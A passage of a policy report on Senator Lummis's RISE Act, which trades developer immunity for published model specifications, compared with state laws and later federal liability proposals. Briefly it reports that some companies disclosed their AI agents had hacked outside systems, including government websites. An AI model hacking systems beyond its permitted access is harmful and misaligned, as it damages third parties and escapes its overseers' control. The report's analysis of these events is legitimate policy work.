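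That would make the distinction between a product and a version important, but the bill defines neither term. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series", which could support either label. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring developers to update their documents by the day they release a new version.

Section 4(c) also contains a smaller drafting error. It refers to the documentation described in subsection (a)(1), but the documentation for professionals is in (a)(2). A court would probably overlook the mistake.

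### Companies that prefer secrecy

The AI Futures Project tentatively endorsed the bill. Its most serious reservation was that a company can keep its specification secret by accepting liability.

Companies would be more likely to publish the required documents if they had more to gain from the immunity. A company that sells diagnostic tools to hospitals would gain a lot, while one that earns most of its money from consumers would gain much less, because the immunity covers only professional use. A company whose specification would embarrass it or alarm the public has the strongest reason to refuse, so the bill is least likely to reveal the goals that Kokotajlo most wants to see. The bill also gives companies no reason to publish anything about models they use only internally.

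A mandate would deal with this better. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute, would require a public specification from companies that make language models primarily for children, and from developers with at least 25 million monthly users whose products minors might foreseeably use. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it, and developers would keep unredacted copies for five years. However, Ball's specification describes the model's principles, rules and priorities, and does not expressly include the system prompt or the guidance for raters. The RISE Act would therefore reveal more about the companies that chose to participate.

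Some members of Congress also favor a mandate. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, a bipartisan bill from March 2026 that would require the makers of the largest models to disclose certain information about how they train them.

### What AI companies already publish

The Future of Life Institute reviewed nine companies' disclosures up to June 3, 2026. Only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, and only Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed documents on how their models should behave. The table shows the institute's findings for four of the companies.

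| Company | System prompts | Document on intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published for Claude's website and mobile apps | Constitution |
| OpenAI | Not published | Model Spec |
| Google | Not published | None in detail |
| xAI | Published for several Grok products | None in detail |

None of the four clearly publishes enough to qualify for the immunity. Anthropic comes closest, and it has kept its prompts fairly current. Its published prompt for Claude Opus 5 lists models from late 2026. But Willison noted in September that Anthropic did not publish prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork. It also left out instructions that Claude's apps add for particular tools. When Willison asked Claude about these instructions, it said they included guidelines on web search and citations, which a lawyer would particularly want to read. A model's account of its own instructions can be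 wrong, but Willison had found similar gaps in 2025.

Anthropic's published prompts also don't apply when another business builds a product on Claude through its programming interface. A lawyer using such a product would need to see the prompt that business wrote.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on a long document about the model's character, which an outsider extracted from the model in 2025. Anthropic confirmed it was authentic and published a new constitution in January 2026. Under the RISE Act, Anthropic would have had to publish the training document before releasing the model.

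OpenAI has a detailed Model Spec and keeps revising it. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The Future of Life Institute reports that human raters follow the Model Spec, but OpenAI says the document does not fully describe its training and internal policies. If raters also receive more detailed instructions, OpenAI would have to publish those as well as its system prompts.

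Google would have the most to add. Its model cards cover known limitations and safety performance, but it updates them only "from time-to-time". xAI would probably need to publish its guidance for raters. As of June, it had not updated its public prompts since December 2025.

The main burden on these companies would be publishing this material, because they already have to write much of it for European regulators. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to report each model's guiding principles, its priorities among instructions, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security.

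### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure whether or not a developer seeks anything in return. The California law covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). By the day it releases such a model, the developer must publish a report with the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use.

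Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost identical rules. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

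These reports would be of little use to a radiologist, because neither law requires developers to publish system prompts, constitutions, guidance for raters or the rate at which a product makes ordinary errors. The laws may also cover few models. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above the computing threshold as of May 2026. The RISE Act has no size threshold, so a small company with a diagnostic tool could earn the immunity, but it would have to publish much more than either state would require of OpenAI.

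The New York and California laws have stronger enforcement than the RISE Act. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. California's law also carries civil penalties. Both states allow redactions on more grounds than the RISE Act, including cybersecurity and public safety, but developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later check what they removed.

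Neither state requires the outside audits that Bullock wants. Large developers only have to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in their assessments of catastrophic risk. CSIS reports that legislators in both states considered making outside evaluations mandatory but dropped the idea, in New York after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the requirement in S.B. 315, but those audits concern catastrophic risks and would not verify how many tumors a diagnostic tool misses.

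## How the bill would override state law and what became of it

Section 4(d) extends the immunity to "any claim arising under State law" over an error that occurs while a professional uses the product for a client. Without this clause, the immunity would give AI developers little protection, because negligence, product liability and malpractice are nearly all matters of state law.

### What section 4(d) would override

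Under the Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so the immunity might override state claims even without section 4(d). But judges are often reluctant to conclude that Congress displaced state tort law by implication, and section 4(d) removes most of that doubt. In the text Congress published, its heading, "Express preemption," makes the purpose clear, although the sentence beneath it provides only that the section "shall apply" to state claims.

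The bill would preserve state claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use. A patient could therefore sue if a company knew that its tool's advertised accuracy was false, but not if the false figure came from a careless test.

The exception for "conduct outside the scope of professional use" clearly preserves suits over consumer chatbots. A patient's lawyer might also argue that it preserves suits over how the company trained its tool, since training a tool is not professional use. That reading would nearly eliminate the immunity, so a court would probably reject it. Congress could rule it out by changing "conduct" to "errors."

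The bill would override state law on lawsuits over AI errors but leave most AI regulation in place. California could still seek a penalty from a developer that failed to publish a safety report the state requires, because the claim would concern the missing report rather than an error by the product. State rules for doctors and lawyers would also stay in force.

The bill would only partly fix the patchwork of state standards that Lummis complained about. A company usually can't move a case to federal court just because its defense is a federal immunity, so state judges would often decide what counts as recklessness or independent judgment, and they could disagree for years. Section 5 also preserves other immunities, so a state could apparently protect developers more than the bill does, but not less.

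The Volunteer Protection Act lets a state opt out for suits in its own courts where every party is a citizen of that state. The RISE Act has no opt-out, so Wyoming could not keep its own rule even in a suit by a Wyoming patient against a Wyoming company.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

When Lummis introduced the bill, Congress was already considering a much broader override of state law. The Republican budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. A release by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, describes a late version that would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving money from a $42 billion federal broadband program.

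The moratorium and the RISE Act would have affected nearly opposite parts of state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) describes the moratorium as displacing all state AI laws except generally applicable ones and replacing them with "essentially nothing". Negligence and product liability law apply to every industry, so under the moratorium the patient with the missed tumor could probably still have sued the company. Under the RISE Act the patient could not sue, but the state could keep its AI regulations.

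The moratorium also had no disclosure condition, so a company would have benefited just as much if it had published nothing about its product.

The moratorium drew opposition from both parties, including in Lummis's own state. Cowboy State Daily reported that Wyoming's governor, Mark Gordon, joined other Republican governors in a letter asking congressional leaders to remove it. The governors argued that people would be at risk until basic rules on safety and fairness could take effect. Two leaders of the Wyoming legislature's committee on AI, a Republican and a Democrat, welcomed the moratorium's removal.

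On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removal, so Lummis voted in favor. Her vote is weak evidence that she objected to overriding state AI laws, because Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair who has led the push for preemption, must have voted the same way.

### Lummis on federal and state power

Lummis explained her position in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, probably in April or early May 2026. The article is undated, but it discusses Mythos, a model Anthropic announced that April, and it was online by May 10.

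Lummis called herself "normally a states' rights girl" but accepted the need for "a certain base level of protection for artificial intelligence". She argued that AI is a matter of interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. When a reporter doubted that any federal AI bill was coming, she replied that even supporters of some preemption of state law had not agreed on how much.

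The RISE Act would preempt relatively little state law, since it covers one kind of claim and protects only developers that publish the required documents. That narrow scope is consistent with Lummis's record of usually siding with the states. But compensating injured people is one of the oldest functions of state law, and her bill would interfere with it more than the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which would probably have left it mostly alone.

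The phrase "base level" is also a little misleading for the RISE Act. A federal minimum usually lets states add stronger protection for the public, but this bill would set a maximum on developers' liability. A state could not let patients sue careless developers who qualified for immunity.

### Later federal proposals

At least seven later federal proposals would affect developers' liability. None appears to offer immunity in exchange for disclosure, and most would make developers easier to sue.

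| Proposal | Date | Effect on developers' exposure to lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | September 2025 | Wider |
| Blackburn's draft | March 2026 | Wider |
| White House framework | March 2026 | Narrower |
| Great American AI Act draft | June 2026 | Largely unchanged |
| Senate duty-of-care talks | September 2026 | Possibly wider, for catastrophic risks |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | October 2026 | Wider, for hacking |
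| CLAIM Act draft | October 2026 | Wider |

The AI LEAD Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people they harm could bring product liability claims, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025).

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium, released a much longer discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, on March 18, 2026. The draft would allow claims against developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft's list of harms includes financial loss, which would matter to the clients of lawyers and financial advisers.

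Blackburn's draft would also make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when both contribute to a harm. If the hospital that deployed the tumor tool and the company that built it were both at fault, the patient could collect the whole $3 million from the company, whereas the RISE Act would have let the company pay nothing.

Two days later, the White House issued recommendations to Congress that took the opposite approach. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that they would shield developers from lawsuits and preempt state laws on developer liability. They do not seem to require any disclosure in return, which makes them more favorable to developers than Lummis's bill. The shield's reach is unclear, though, because the recommendations would also preserve some generally applicable state laws, according to Morgan Lewis' *White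 House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026).

On liability, Blackburn's draft conflicts with the White House's recommendations. Morgan Lewis considered the draft the clearest example of how Congress could turn those recommendations into law, which may be true of other subjects.

#### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act comes closest to the exchange in Lummis's bill, because it combines disclosure with relief from state law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would make disclosure mandatory and give developers relief from state regulation, but not immunity from lawsuits by injured people.

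Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. Violating the safety rules could cost them up to $1 million a day. The draft would also block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, states that people would keep their common law remedies, including product liability claims.

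Charlie Bullock thinks the draft would do more harm than good as written because it would block too many state laws, but he praises its disclosure rules. Under those rules, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the model cards that large developers publish, which would be clearer than the RISE Act's comparison with industry peers.

The draft would do less to inform professionals about smaller companies' products. It would preempt a California law that requires developers of any size to post a summary of their training data, so a start-up that trained its own diagnostic model might have to publish less than it does now. The RISE Act would give that start-up a reason to disclose more.

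#### The shift toward developer liability

In September, Senate negotiators including Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a duty of care for the developers of the most advanced models. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that states could no longer enforce their own laws on some of those risks.

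Breach of a duty of care is the usual basis of a negligence suit, so the plan could have exposed developers to more liability. But the negotiators were still working out the terms, and Rozen did not report whether victims could sue. Even if they could, the duty would not have helped the radiologist's patient, because a missed tumor is not a catastrophic risk.

By then, much of the debate concerned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Several companies had disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes.

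The Trump administration now spoke favorably of liability. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, took a similar view. Both preferred existing liability law to new rules, which is hard to reconcile with the shield the White House had recommended in March.

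Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish whether an AI system's developer or its user should pay for harm it causes. Lummis complained of the same uncertainty in 2025 and concluded that developers needed protection. In October 2026, members of both parties were citing that uncertainty to argue for more liability.

Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. It would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

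Hawley had first described the plan as liability for reckless design, which would have been consistent with the RISE Act because Lummis's bill already leaves developers liable for recklessness. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes a stricter test, under which a developer that failed to take reasonable precautions would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. That is close to ordinary negligence, which the RISE Act would excuse in professional use. The two bills would seldom conflict, though, because breaking into a computer is usually not a false or incomplete output.

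Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified on September 30 at Hawley's hearing on rogue agents. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo urged Congress to make developers disclose incident logs to third parties, along with how much computing power they devote to alignment and control research. This is consistent with his 2025 objection that the RISE Act left disclosure optional.

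Trahan released her own liability proposal, the CLAIM Act, on October 7. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Felix Shipkevich's warning about limitless exposure is therefore a stronger objection to the CLAIM Act than to ordinary negligence law.

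### The bill's record in Congress

The RISE Act made no visible progress. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it. As of April 2026, AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a bill tracker, listed no cosponsors and no action after introduction. In June, LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2081* listed no companion bill. In July, PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still showed the bill in committee, with no recorded hearings or amendments. There is no sign of later action.

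The Respond, Innovate, Succeed, and Empower Act (S. 3589), also called the RISE Act, is unrelated to Lummis's bill. It reached the Senate's calendar in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

This record suggests that few senators were eager to support the idea, even though the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, wanted Congress to override state AI laws. It doesn't show that they rejected it, because most bills never leave committee. Cruz told Raw Story in the spring that he was still working out which measures would have the most impact and could win enough votes.

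Congress did not vote on the bill before its proposed effective date, December 1, 2025. The immunity would cover acts or omissions from that date on, so if Congress enacted the text unchanged, it would apply retroactively. A patient injured in January 2026 could lose a claim that was valid at the time of the injury. Few developers would benefit, however, because they would need to have published all the required documents before deploying the product. A revived bill would presumably have a later date.

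Lummis did not seek re-election. Republican Harriet Hageman won her seat on November 3, 2026, defeating Democrat James Byrd, as the Associated Press' *Republican Harriet Hageman wins election to U.S. Senate from Wyoming* (2026) reported. If the RISE Act has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and another member would have to reintroduce it under a new number. Hageman does not appear to have taken a position on it, and no successor bill has surfaced. Lummis was the RISE Act's only listed sponsor, so there is no cosponsor with an obvious reason to revive it.
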